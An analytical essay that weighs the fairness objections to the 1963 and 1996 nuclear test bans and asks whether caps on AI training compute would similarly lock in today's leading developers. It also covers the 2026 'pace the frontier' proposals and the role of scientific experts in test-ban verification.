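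In May 1954, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, discussed an American proposal for an international agency that would own uranium mines and license nuclear plants everywhere. In *Atomic energy can be used for peaceful purposes*, Nehru (1954) argued that even equal restrictions on nuclear power would hurt India more than industrial countries, which had plenty of other energy. He said India would accept limits "in common with other countries", but not control dominated by a few of them.

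The wording of the test bans is also slightly unequal. Any amendment to the 1963 treaty needs the consent of a majority of members, including the United States, Britain and Russia. In 1988 Mexico, Indonesia, Peru, Sri Lanka, Yugoslavia and Venezuela proposed extending the treaty to underground tests. Enough other members backed them to force a conference in January 1991, but the United States made clear it would block any amendment, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

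The comprehensive treaty cannot take effect until 44 particular states ratify it. While governments were still arguing over this rule, Mexico's delegate, Antonio de Icaza, said that naming particular states could be discriminatory because it made their interests count for more. India, which was likely to be named, objected instead that the rule would put pressure on its sovereign right to stay out. The United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996) summarises both speeches.

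### The objection, premise by premise

The full case against a test ban runs:

1. The leading nuclear powers have already learned most of what they need from testing.
2. The ban stops other countries from learning the same things, while the leaders can keep improving their weapons by permitted methods.
3. The leaders keep their arsenals and make no firm promise to give them up.
4. The ban therefore helps to make a temporary lead permanent.
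5. Countries that are behind may fairly refuse such a rule.

China came closest to making the whole argument. On 31 July 1963 its government called the new treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world", as quoted in Taiwan Today, a magazine hostile to Beijing. In proposals printed in Peking Review (1963), China called for a conference of all heads of government to abolish nuclear weapons. As first steps, countries would close their foreign bases, set up nuclear-free zones, stop trading weapons and the data needed to make them, and end all tests, including underground ones.

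In September 1963, Premier Zhou Enlai told a Kenyan delegation that the leading powers no longer needed atmospheric tests because they had "already gotten the essential data" (Wilson Center's *Zhou Enlai's Discussion with a Kenyan African National Federation Delegation (Excerpt)* (1963)). He added that the United States had carried out three underground tests since signing the treaty. In August, China's foreign minister, Chen Yi, had told Pakistan's ambassador that making underground tests legitimate would create "a nuclear and political monopoly" (Wilson Center's *Record of Conversation between Premier Zhou Enlai, Vice Premier Chen Yi* (1963)).

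Zhou's claim about the data was mostly right, although the superpowers had still learned something from their latest tests. The charge of monopoly was weaker because the treaty also let newcomers test underground, though a first test was harder to carry out there.

De Gaulle's objection was about arsenals, as France would not stop short of the weapons other powers already had. At a press conference in late July he said that the treaty would neither remove the danger of nuclear war nor slow the arms race, and that only complete disarmament could. Time's *Cold War* quotes him as saying that it "cannot inconvenience anybody, and in any case, not us". He did not claim that the ban would hold France back, because he had no intention of joining it.

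In 1996, India objected that the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty allowed weapons work in laboratories and contained no promise to disarm. Its negotiator, Arundhati Ghose, wanted to remove the word "explosion" so that the treaty would also ban non-explosive tests and computer simulation. Without that change, she said, it was only a "nuclear weapon test explosion ban treaty", according to Outlook India's *The scope of CTBT*. On 20 August she warned that subcritical tests, simulation and laser experiments would lead to a fourth generation of nuclear weapons. Iran's delegate also said that a treaty allowing such work was not comprehensive.

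The laboratory exemption did favour countries that could check their simulations against many past tests, and India had only one. So far the exemption has preserved the American lead more than extended it, because American laboratories have mostly maintained old designs.

India's demand on disarmament varied. In January 1996 it submitted three papers, some of which tied the treaty to a timetable for nuclear disarmament, according to the Acronym Institute. In August Ghose said India had sought only a commitment to negotiate the elimination of nuclear weapons within a reasonable period, without a specific time-frame, according to a United Nations summary (1996). Three weeks later another Indian diplomat, Prakash Shah, again called for a "well-defined time-frame" (United Nations' *Press Conference Sponsored by India* (1996)). The five recognised nuclear powers repeatedly rejected a commitment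 with a deadline, and the treaty did not include the milder version either.

### Why India accepted one ban and refused the next

India had a good claim to have started the discussion of limiting nuclear tests. On 2 April 1954, a month after the Castle Bravo test, Nehru asked for a "standstill" on nuclear explosions. His statement, recorded in the House of the People's *Parliamentary Debates* (1954), expressed sympathy for the Japanese fishermen and concern that Asians always seemed to be nearest to these experiments. India sent it to the UN's Disarmament Commission within a week. The nuclear powers were slow to take up the proposal. When an MP asked a year later whether Britain would support it, the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, replied that the question did not yet arise (Hansard, 1955).

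Nehru wanted a standstill on nuclear test explosions even if limits on production and stockpiles had to "await more substantial agreements". The 1963 treaty gave him much of what he had asked for, and India signed it three days after the original parties.

In 1996 critics accused India of going back on its word because it had voted nine months earlier for a UN resolution supporting a comprehensive ban. When a reporter raised this, Shah answered that India had been the first to propose a test ban and would still negotiate one linked to eliminating nuclear weapons within a fixed time (United Nations (1996)). Nehru's 1954 proposal had no such link, so India's policy had changed more than Shah suggested.

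India had several reasons to change its position on a test ban. The 1963 treaty allowed underground testing, and India tested underground in 1974. The comprehensive treaty would ban such tests. China had become a nuclear power in 1964 and had carried out 45 tests, and Pakistan was working on a bomb. In 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had also extended it indefinitely, which made its division between nuclear and non-nuclear states look permanent. Ghose's *Negotiating the CTBT* opens with an Indian foreign minister's complaint that the nuclear powers had never kept their side of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain.

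The American negotiator, Stephen Ledogar, called India "insincere" and said that it opposed the treaty only to keep its nuclear option, RFE/RL (1996) reported. India's nuclear tests in May 1998 suggest that he was largely right about its wish to keep that option. But Ghose had been fairly open about it. In June 1996 she told the conference that India could not accept restraints on its capability while other countries refused to eliminate their weapons, and that national security would now be a key factor in its decision. Perhaps India would have signed if the nuclear powers had promised to disarm by a certain date, but they were so unlikely to do so that India could demand it without risking its nuclear option.

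France and China had dropped their objections by then, without getting the disarmament they had demanded in 1963. France had carried out eight tests when de Gaulle refused the first treaty, and more than 200 when it signed the comprehensive ban. China's total had risen from none to 45. China signed second, after the United States, while repeating its call for the destruction of all nuclear weapons, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Both governments evidently found a test ban easier to accept once they had their own test data. This casts doubt on their stated reasons in 1963, but it supports the claim that a ban disadvantages latecomers more.

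### Replies from countries without the bomb

Countries without nuclear weapons had suffered from fallout and had called for test bans for years, so the great powers did not simply impose the bans on them. The UN General Assembly passed about a dozen resolutions on testing before the 1963 treaty. Non-nuclear states also proposed the failed 1991 amendment, which would have made the treaty stricter for everyone. Its failure also shows that the nuclear powers controlled the pace of restrictions.

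Most countries were willing to join. The 1963 treaty had 124 members forty years later, as Kimball and Boese note, and the General Assembly approved the comprehensive treaty by 158 votes to 3. These numbers are weaker evidence of fairness than they seem, because most of the countries had no plans to test and gave up almost nothing. Some also had other motives in 1963. In Time's view, East Germany wanted recognition as a state, and Israel, which was working on a bomb, wanted to look as peace-loving as Egypt.

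Several governments agreed with much of the objection, including that the leading nuclear states were keeping an advantage, but signed anyway. In August 1963 Pakistan's ambassador told Zhou that his country would join the treaty but would say at the signing that it would become "empty and worthless" unless bans on underground testing and on the spread of nuclear weapons soon followed. Bangladesh's delegate said in June 1996 that the comprehensive ban would matter only if it restrained the existing nuclear states as well as stopping new ones.

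Their position makes sense if a ban leaves every country safer than it would be without one. A country can give up more than its neighbour under a rule and still be better off overall. The Soviet government answered China in roughly this way, saying that banning all tests or abolishing nuclear weapons would have been better, but that the partial ban was still "a good and useful thing for the people" (Marxists Internet Archive (1963)).

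Zhou denied that a test ban would make China safer, arguing that countries without the bomb would restrict themselves and still face nuclear threats from those that had it. For a country like Ireland, which had no nuclear programme and no nuclear enemy, less fallout was a clear gain. China had much more to lose by giving up tests, because it had quarrelled with one superpower and regarded the other as an enemy. The argument that a ban would make countries safer therefore holds for most of them but is weakest for the few that the ban was meant to restrain.

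### If the leaders had given up their test data

Suppose that in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had given the results of all their tests to every country that signed the test ban treaty. A newcomer could have avoided many of the mistakes that the three powers had needed explosions to discover. This would have addressed much of Zhou's complaint about knowledge, but not de Gaulle's complaint about arsenals, or India's later one, because the three powers would still have had thousands of warheads.

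Sharing the data would also have helped any signatory that had enough fissile material build better bombs. A country that wanted no nuclear weapons would have gained nothing from the data and might have ended up with more nuclear-armed neighbours. Sharing would have made the ban fairer to countries that wanted the bomb at the expense of those that did not. China was not publicly asking for this, since its own proposals would have banned countries from exporting or importing such data.

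Kennedy's hint of nuclear help for France was a small version of the idea. *Letter From President Kennedy to President de Gaulle*, which reached de Gaulle on 25 July, offered to "explore alternatives" that might make French tests in the banned environments unnecessary. One argument for helping France was fairness, because France had been working on a bomb since 1955 and the United States had already helped Britain.

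George Ball, the under secretary of state, thought that helping France would create new grievances. In *Memorandum from Ball to President Kennedy, July 22*, he warned that West Germany would see itself condemned to "permanent discrimination", that China would press Moscow for similar help, and that poorer countries would conclude that white Western nations would share the bomb only with one another. He expected the offer to do harm even if de Gaulle turned it down. Zhou proved him partly right in September by telling the Kenyans that America was offering France the data to become a great nuclear power.

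The leading nuclear states could instead have destroyed their test data. That would have narrowed the gap without helping anyone build a bomb, and in 1996 it would have made simulation much less useful. But nobody could have proved that no copies survived, and the leading states would have kept their tested warheads and the designers. As the designers retired, governments might also have lost confidence in their old weapons and wanted to test again.

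A fairer ban would have had to take something else from the leading nuclear powers, such as their underground tests or part of their arsenals. China and India both asked for such limits, which would have reduced the leading powers' advantage without spreading knowledge of how to make bombs. But in 1963, Kennedy would probably have lost the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff if he had given up underground tests.

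## Whether caps on training would favour today's leaders

The test bans left the leading nuclear powers with everything they had already learned. A training cap might do the same for today's leading AI developers, depending on where governments set it and what they do about existing models.

### Four kinds of cap

People who argue about slowing AI often have different limits in mind. Suppose that a leader's largest training run used 10^27 FLOP and a follower's used 10^26, and that without a cap each would make its largest run five times bigger every year. Governments could choose:

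- a ceiling above today's largest run, say 10^28 FLOP
- a freeze at the size of today's largest run, 10^27
- a ceiling below it, say 10^25, with existing models kept in use
- the same low ceiling, with larger existing models withdrawn

After two years, the largest models in use would be:

| Limit | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5×10^28 | 2.5×10^27 | 10 times |
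| 10^28 | 10^28 | 2.5×10^27 | 4 times |
| 10^27 (freeze) | 10^27 | 10^27 | None |
| 10^25, existing models kept | 10^27 | 10^26 | 10 times |
| 10^25, larger models withdrawn | 10^25 | 10^25 | None |

A cap on training protects the leader most when it is set low and existing models may be kept, because followers are then barred from training a model as large as the one the leader already has. Scher and colleagues propose such a cap in their draft treaty, at 10^24 FLOP. They still list the loss of the American lead among the treaty's drawbacks, presumably because the United States could no longer extend that lead.

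Only a freeze lets a follower catch up, though this design is easy to confuse with one. In 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, the presenter says that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and people could still use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which is true under both designs.

Governments can sometimes make a company withdraw a model. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend its most capable models, which the company could do only by switching them off for everyone. Anthropic pointed out that rival systems had the same vulnerability. No government can recall a model once its weights are published, so a general withdrawal would mainly hurt companies that keep theirs private.

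The 1963 test ban is most like the low ceiling that lets developers keep their existing models, because each country kept the designs it had already tested. The freeze, if applied to nuclear testing, would have let every country continue until it had carried out as many tests as the United States. France had carried out six by the end of 1962, so it could have carried out nearly 300 more.

### How soon a follower could draw level

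Under the freeze, the follower needs to make its largest run ten times bigger. At fivefold growth a year, that takes

ln 10 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 1.4 years.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* likewise equates a tenfold advantage in total computing power with a lead of one to two years. Many developers would eventually reach any fixed limit. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would rise from 10 by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030.

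Training computation is only a rough guide to how far behind a follower is. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150 on its capabilities index and estimates that training it took 6.6×10^25 FLOP. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, scored 148 with about an eleventh of GPT-5's computation. xAI's Grok 4 scored 147, though it took perhaps 5×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI labels its computation estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but they suggest that a follower can come close to a leader's model without as large a training run.

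That uncertainty also complicates drafting a freeze, because negotiators would need to know the size of the largest run. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* says that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models to themselves for months. If governments froze training at the largest publicly known run when the leader had already trained a bigger model privately, the freeze would work like a low ceiling, and nobody else could legally match that model.

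### What a leader keeps under a freeze

A freeze would let the follower match the size of the leader's largest training run, but the leader would still have more chips, data, users and researchers. With ten times as many chips, it could finish ten permitted runs while the follower finished one, then release the best model. It could also run more experiments. In 2024 OpenAI spent less than a tenth of its research computing budget on final training runs, so most of that budget could still go to other work under a freeze.

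ChinaTalk reports an estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. It argues that the Americans could give up a lot of this and lose less ground than people expect, because each further step in capability takes several times more computation. If runs normally grow fivefold a year, a developer that loses half its computing power falls back by

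ln 2 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.43 years,

or about five months. Losing three-quarters would cost it about ten months.

If the leader slows down, followers also have less to copy. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six or seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not learn from American models and methods. It concludes that the United States could limit its companies' computing power without an agreement with China and probably stay ahead. Scher and colleagues are less hopeful, estimating that the nearest Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause. They are considering a complete halt, whereas ChinaTalk assumes that American companies continue at a slower pace. ChinaTalk also says there is little evidence on how much Chinese companies gain from copying.

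### Licences and fixed shares

A flat cap narrows the gap between large and small developers, but other rules could preserve or widen it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies might have to devote at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serving outside customers and 25 per cent to published safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. A company with 100,000 chips could then use 5,000 to improve its models, and one with 10,000 could use 500, so the larger company would keep its tenfold advantage. A newcomer with few customers might have to leave chips idle to meet the 70 per cent requirement.

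The AI Futures Project also suggests letting companies use an AI model for research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This would reduce the advantage of having a better private model, because companies would usually have released a model publicly before they could use it in their own research.

Licensing would probably favour large companies. A government might require a licence for any training run above a certain size, with security checks and outside audits. If these cost every company $20 million a year, they would equal 0.4 per cent of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on computing for research in 2024, but 14 per cent of the $141 million that the Chinese developer MiniMax spent in a year. Lawmakers can exempt companies with low revenue, though Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden.

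In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, say that any policy should avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious laboratories and countries, and should not create a regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies. A voluntary or purely national cap risks putting the more cautious at a disadvantage, while an expensive licence risks concentrating power.

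### What the laboratory heads asked for

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI progress, but not for a cap on FLOP. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading AI company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that this "does not mean halting model training". He hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI".

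OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk also endorsed the call, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding releases would do little to stop a leading company from extending its lead in private.

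More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July asking the American government to help develop ways to slow automated AI research, though not all of them wanted those methods used. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one signatory from Google thought deliberate slowing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

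In November Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to stop AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pace frontier development. He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), he also said that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its models against theft and improve its alignment work. The company would also wait 14 days after training a model that advanced the frontier before using it to help improve later ones.

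### The suspicion of self-interest

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to go public. They would require rivals to adopt testing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also doubts that evaluators could stay independent while working beside much better-paid employees whose jobs they might want. He would rather the government enforced the rules. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes more bluntly that slowing the "frontier" sounds like statesmanship but "functions like a moat".

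The charge fits some designs better than others. Compulsory audits and evaluators are fixed costs, which a large company can bear more easily than a small one. A freeze at the size of the largest training run would hurt the leader, because rivals could catch up quickly. Amodei says that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Once rivals caught up, Anthropic would find it harder to charge more than they do. But Amodei has not proposed a freeze, so its effect on Anthropic does not answer Karpf.

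The six-week delay is better evidence that Anthropic will accept some loss, although outsiders have only the company's own account of how much the delay mattered. Anthropic also chose how long the delay would last.

Agreements between rivals are similarly suspect under American competition law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a joint promise to slow down could count as an illegal agreement to restrict output. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support.

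### Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump has refused to slow American AI. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* attributes the refusal to fear of losing ground to China. His administration is more open to oversight that does not limit training. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the president and leading technology companies signed in September, supports steps similar to embedded evaluators. Lotz reports growing calls for new restrictions as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift.

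The Chinese reaction was also hostile. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Global Times, a state-run newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". This is a newspaper's view rather than a negotiating position, but Beijing does say it wants a body open to the whole world. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* reports that China's top diplomat said his government was speeding up work on a global organisation for AI cooperation.

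The complaint about barriers has some basis. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety, but he also wants to keep American controls on chip exports so that authoritarian states don't build powerful AI first. Anthropic says in a policy paper that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment". According to an analysis in that paper, reported by The Decoder, the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would supply only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

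A treaty freeze would set the same limit for both countries, but export controls could delay China in reaching it. If a shortage of chips meant that China's training runs only doubled in size each year, it would need 3.3 years to catch up instead of 1.4. At 50 per cent growth a year, it would need 5.7 years.

### Open models and countries without large data centres

Developers of open-weight models publish the models' parameters for anyone to download. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that these models lagged the best closed models by four months. That lag corresponds to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer in some fields. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity.

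Models that lag only slightly in capability may have been trained with far less compute. Epoch AI estimates that leading open models, from DeepSeek-V3.2 to Kimi K2.5, took about 4×10^24 to 6×10^24 FLOP to train. A freeze at 10^27 FLOP would let their developers make runs more than 170 times larger. A ceiling of 10^24 would stop them from repeating even their current runs, while OpenAI and Anthropic could continue selling models trained with much more compute. A licence could also exclude open developers if it required them to be able to withdraw a model after release.

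Countries without large data centres would give up little at first under any of these caps. They could lose more later if they wanted to train their own large models or depended on foreign companies for access. Some would also have little say in the rules. The Toda Peace Institute criticises Amodei for starting with a coalition of democracies and leaving universal membership as a longer-term aspiration. The draft by Scher and colleagues is open to every country, but the United States and China would initially make up its Executive Council. It offers other countries security and access to computing for permitted uses, and those that stay out could face sanctions.

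The Australian Institute of International Affairs thinks middle powers such as Australia could help draft standards that Washington and Beijing would not propose to each other. It doubts that middle powers could enforce a pause, and recommends rules that would benefit a country whatever its rivals did, such as requiring human control over decisions to kill.

### Why a leader might refuse

In War on the Rocks, Daley considers an agreement to declare and monitor large training runs, which would require less of both sides than a cap. It could appeal to both if neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. But if a large enough lead in AI would be permanent and decisive, the leader has no incentive to join, while a country that is behind may welcome limits.

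The same reasoning applies to a cap, although fear of an accident could change the leader's mind. As an invented example, suppose that each side values winning the race at 100, losing it at 0 and a disaster at −100. If there is no disaster, the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning and the follower 20 per cent. If d is the chance of disaster, racing is worth

80(1−d) − 100d = 80 − 180d to the leader, and
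20(1−d) − 100d = 20 − 120d to the follower.

Suppose also that an agreement removes the danger. A freeze that lets the follower catch up is worth 40 to each side, while a low cap on training that lets both sides keep their existing models is worth 55 to the leader and 15 to the follower.

| Agreement | Leader prefers it to racing if d is above | Follower prefers it to racing if d is above |
|---|---|---|
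| Freeze at the leader's level | 22% | 0% |
| Low ceiling, existing models kept | 14% | 4% |

If the leader were certain to win barring a disaster, it would accept the freeze only if d were above 30 per cent. These thresholds depend on invented values, but they show how the design can determine who joins. The leader is easier to persuade if it keeps its advantage, and the follower is easier to persuade if it can catch up.

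Scher and colleagues cite Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that AI leads to catastrophe for civilisation. In this example, a leader with that view might accept or refuse either agreement. It might also refuse because it doubted the other side would comply.

### Whether a follower would accept a freeze

Kluth thinks that while China is slightly behind, Beijing sees no way to slow down without losing. That is a strong objection to stopping all new training at once. According to Semafor, the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* proposes that the United States and China jointly pause frontier research for about two years. A pause before Chinese companies caught up would preserve the American lead in models, though those companies could still put existing models to wider use.

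A freeze at the size of the largest American run would require less of Beijing. In the worked example, China could keep making its runs bigger for 1.4 years before reaching the limit. It would then have to trust that the United States had no larger model in secret and was not gaining too much from its extra chips. Beijing would probably also ask for looser export controls, which Amodei wants to keep.

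The Soviet Union refused a missile freeze in 1964, when it was far behind, and accepted one on launchers in 1972, when it was ahead in numbers. This suggests that a follower's willingness to accept a freeze depends on how far behind it is. A freeze on training runs could be easier for the follower to accept than the 1964 proposal, because the follower could still catch up after signing. For the same reason, an American government that believed "whoever wins AI wins" would find such a freeze harder to accept.

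## The scientists who made test limits negotiable

The United States and China could freeze training at the size of the largest run only if they agreed on how large that run was. In 1958 the negotiators of a nuclear test ban had a similar problem. They did not know how small an underground explosion their instruments could identify, so they turned to physicists and seismologists.

### Experts, lobbies and advisers

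Political scientists call a group of this kind an epistemic community, a network of experts who share causal beliefs and standards of evidence and whose advice shapes policy. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, requires the members to have four things in common:

- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes a problem and which policies would help
- standards for judging evidence
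- a policy aim to which they apply their expertise

A lobby also has values and an aim, but its members need not agree about causes. Haas suggests that if new evidence undermined their causal beliefs, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate, while a lobby would carry on. A government agency mostly protects its mission and budget. A government's own advisers may belong to an epistemic community, but leaders sometimes consult them only to justify a decision they have already made. People in the same profession don't necessarily form an epistemic community either. Edward Teller and Hans Bethe were both eminent physicists, but they took opposite sides on a test ban.

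Cross (2013) complains in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most research on epistemic communities has looked only at scientists, and at one case at a time. If experts gave advice and a treaty followed, that alone does not show that their advice was necessary.

### Pugwash

In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. The meetings became regular. Participants spoke for themselves, so a Soviet physicist could explore an idea without committing Moscow to it. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* credits such scientists' conferences with laying groundwork for the 1963 treaty.

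Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) cite a distinction between direct influence on government policy and indirect influence. Pugwash came closest to direct influence in September 1962, when American and Soviet participants proposed sealed, automatic seismometers, or "black boxes", as a partial substitute for inspectors. The Soviet government took up the idea within months. James Goodby told ADST that he took a National Geographic map to the Soviet mission and marked with crosses where Washington wanted its instruments, and the Soviet side did the same. The talks still failed over the number of inspections.

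The political scientist Matthew Evangelista later studied Pugwash in Soviet archives. Writing for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, he says only that he learned "something of the impact" Pugwash had on Soviet policy. His lecture *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023) lists successes, partial successes and failures of movements like Pugwash.

Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) makes a larger claim for experts inside one country, arguing that an American epistemic community was central to creating the international understanding of arms control. Leaders had no experience of nuclear war, so their expectations depended on these experts' theories and models. An influence on how leaders think is harder to trace or disprove than an influence on one proposal.

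### Geneva, 1958

In April 1958 Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides work out how to monitor a test ban. Khrushchev at first objected that a ban was a political matter, then agreed. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) explains that the Soviets saw the meeting as a formality on the way to a treaty, but the Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, while the State Department sent three fairly junior observers.

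The Conference of Experts met in Geneva that July and August. The scientists readily agreed that instruments could detect tests in the atmosphere and the oceans. For underground tests, they had seismic records of only one nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton American Rainier test of September 1957. They also had only one accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake, which was by the direction the ground first moved. The ground should first rise at every distant station after an explosion, while it first drops at some stations after an earthquake.

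The delegations put forward three networks of monitoring stations, which they called control posts:

| Source | Control posts | What the network was supposed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet proposal | 100 to 110 | Detect atmospheric tests, leaving underground ones to existing earthquake stations |
| American calculation | About 650 | Identify 90% of underground events equivalent to 1 kiloton or more |
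| British proposal | 160 to 170, plus ten ships | Identify 90% of underground events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more |

The conference recommended a system based on the British proposal. It was partly a bargain. The number of posts lay between the Soviet and American figures, and the scientists raised the threshold from 1 kiloton to 5 so that the smaller network would be sufficient. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, the experts estimated that between 20 earthquakes a year (the Soviet estimate) and 100 (the American one) would still look like explosions of about 5 kilotons, and that inspectors might have to search 40 to 80 square miles for each. The scientists did not settle whether a government could veto an inspection.

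### The consensus weakens

In October 1958 the United States carried out seven more underground explosions, five of which produced useful seismic data. Senior officials and science advisers met in Washington on 30 December to discuss the results, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. The seismic signals were about 60 per cent as strong as the Geneva experts had expected, and the first motion was harder to see. A group of seismologists concluded that what those experts had said about 5 kilotons applied "more nearly to about 20 KT".

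Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, asked how airtight a control system needed to be, a question no one could answer by measurement. Officials discussed more inspections, better instruments and a rule that would allow small underground tests.

The papers for the meeting also contain an early version of the 1963 treaty. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted to ban only tests that instruments could detect and identify, beginning with tests in the atmosphere. Eisenhower's science advisers noted that such a ban would answer public concern about fallout but "probably, in the long run, have little effect on weapon development". The commission had opposed a test ban, so the new doubts about seismology suited it.

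Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data. In November 1959 they agreed to another technical meeting, which the historian Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, reconstructs from the verbatim records. The two sides disagreed about which seismometers to trust, which stations to leave out and which magnitude scale to use. From the same explosions they derived different formulas for the magnitude M of a test with a yield of Y kilotons:

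American: M = 3.65 + log₁₀(Y)
Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log₁₀(Y)

The formulas give similar magnitudes at 20 kilotons, 4.95 and 5.07, but differ more at 1 kiloton, where they give 3.65 and 4.20. Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, so this gap greatly changed the estimated number of earthquakes larger than a 1-kiloton explosion. The Americans estimated 25,000 a year worldwide, while the Soviet scientists' final figure was 3,000. The formulas account for a factor of only about 3.5 (10^0.55) in this eightfold difference, so the other disputes must have contributed too.

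Barth finds that every scientist's position matched his nationality, but finds no evidence that either side argued in bad faith. The two delegations lacked shared standards of evidence, so they were not a single epistemic community by Haas's definition.

Later research supports the Soviet scientists' optimism about detection more than the arguments they gave for it. By the modern formulas given earlier, a 1-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of about 3.9 in Nevada and 4.45 at Semipalatinsk. Magnitude scales have changed since 1959, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that even the Soviet scientists underestimated how easy tests in their own country would be to detect. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as Washington had wanted in 1963. The network proposed in 1958, which nobody built, would have done about ten times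 better.

### Teller's objection to the experts

Teller complained that the experts had ignored deliberate cheating. At his suggestion, scientists at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, studied nuclear explosions inside huge underground cavities. They calculated that a cavity could make the seismic signal up to 300 times weaker, so a 300-kiloton explosion might look like one of about 1 kiloton.

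At the 1959 talks, Bethe defended the theory that setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity would muffle its seismic signal, even though he supported a test ban and the theory made one harder to get. The Soviet scientists replied that a cavity would make no difference to the signal, or might even strengthen it. The basic idea was right, but digging such a large cavity in secret would be very difficult. *Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) says that opponents of a ban made exaggerated claims for the theory.

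Supporters of a ban had also gone beyond their expertise. In early 1958 a panel under Bethe reported that a ban would pose small risks to the United States and bring large political advantages. Richards and Zavales point out that the panel included no diplomats or political scientists. Seismologists could estimate what share of 5-kiloton explosions a network would identify, but they had no special authority to say whether that share was good enough.

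### Preparing for a treaty that did not yet exist

In 1976 governments at the Geneva disarmament talks set up the Group of Scientific Experts, following a Swedish proposal. Its members came from national seismological institutes and had a narrower task than their predecessors in 1958. They designed a worldwide exchange of seismic data and tested it in large trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995, but left governments to decide whether it was good enough for a treaty. When governments negotiated a comprehensive ban in the mid-1990s, they could base the monitoring network on a system that seismologists from many countries had already tried out.

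Scientists outside government took a more public approach. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests, but President Ronald Reagan declined to join him. In May 1986 Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed that the group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences jointly run seismic stations around both countries' test sites. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, sought government approval over a weekend and signed the agreement.

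American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan on 9 July and began setting up three stations around the Semipalatinsk site. Two years later Soviet seismologists went to Nevada. The teams set off chemical explosions to learn how well the rock at each site carried seismic waves. Uncertainty about the rock had led to American accusations that Soviet tests exceeded the 150-kiloton limit.

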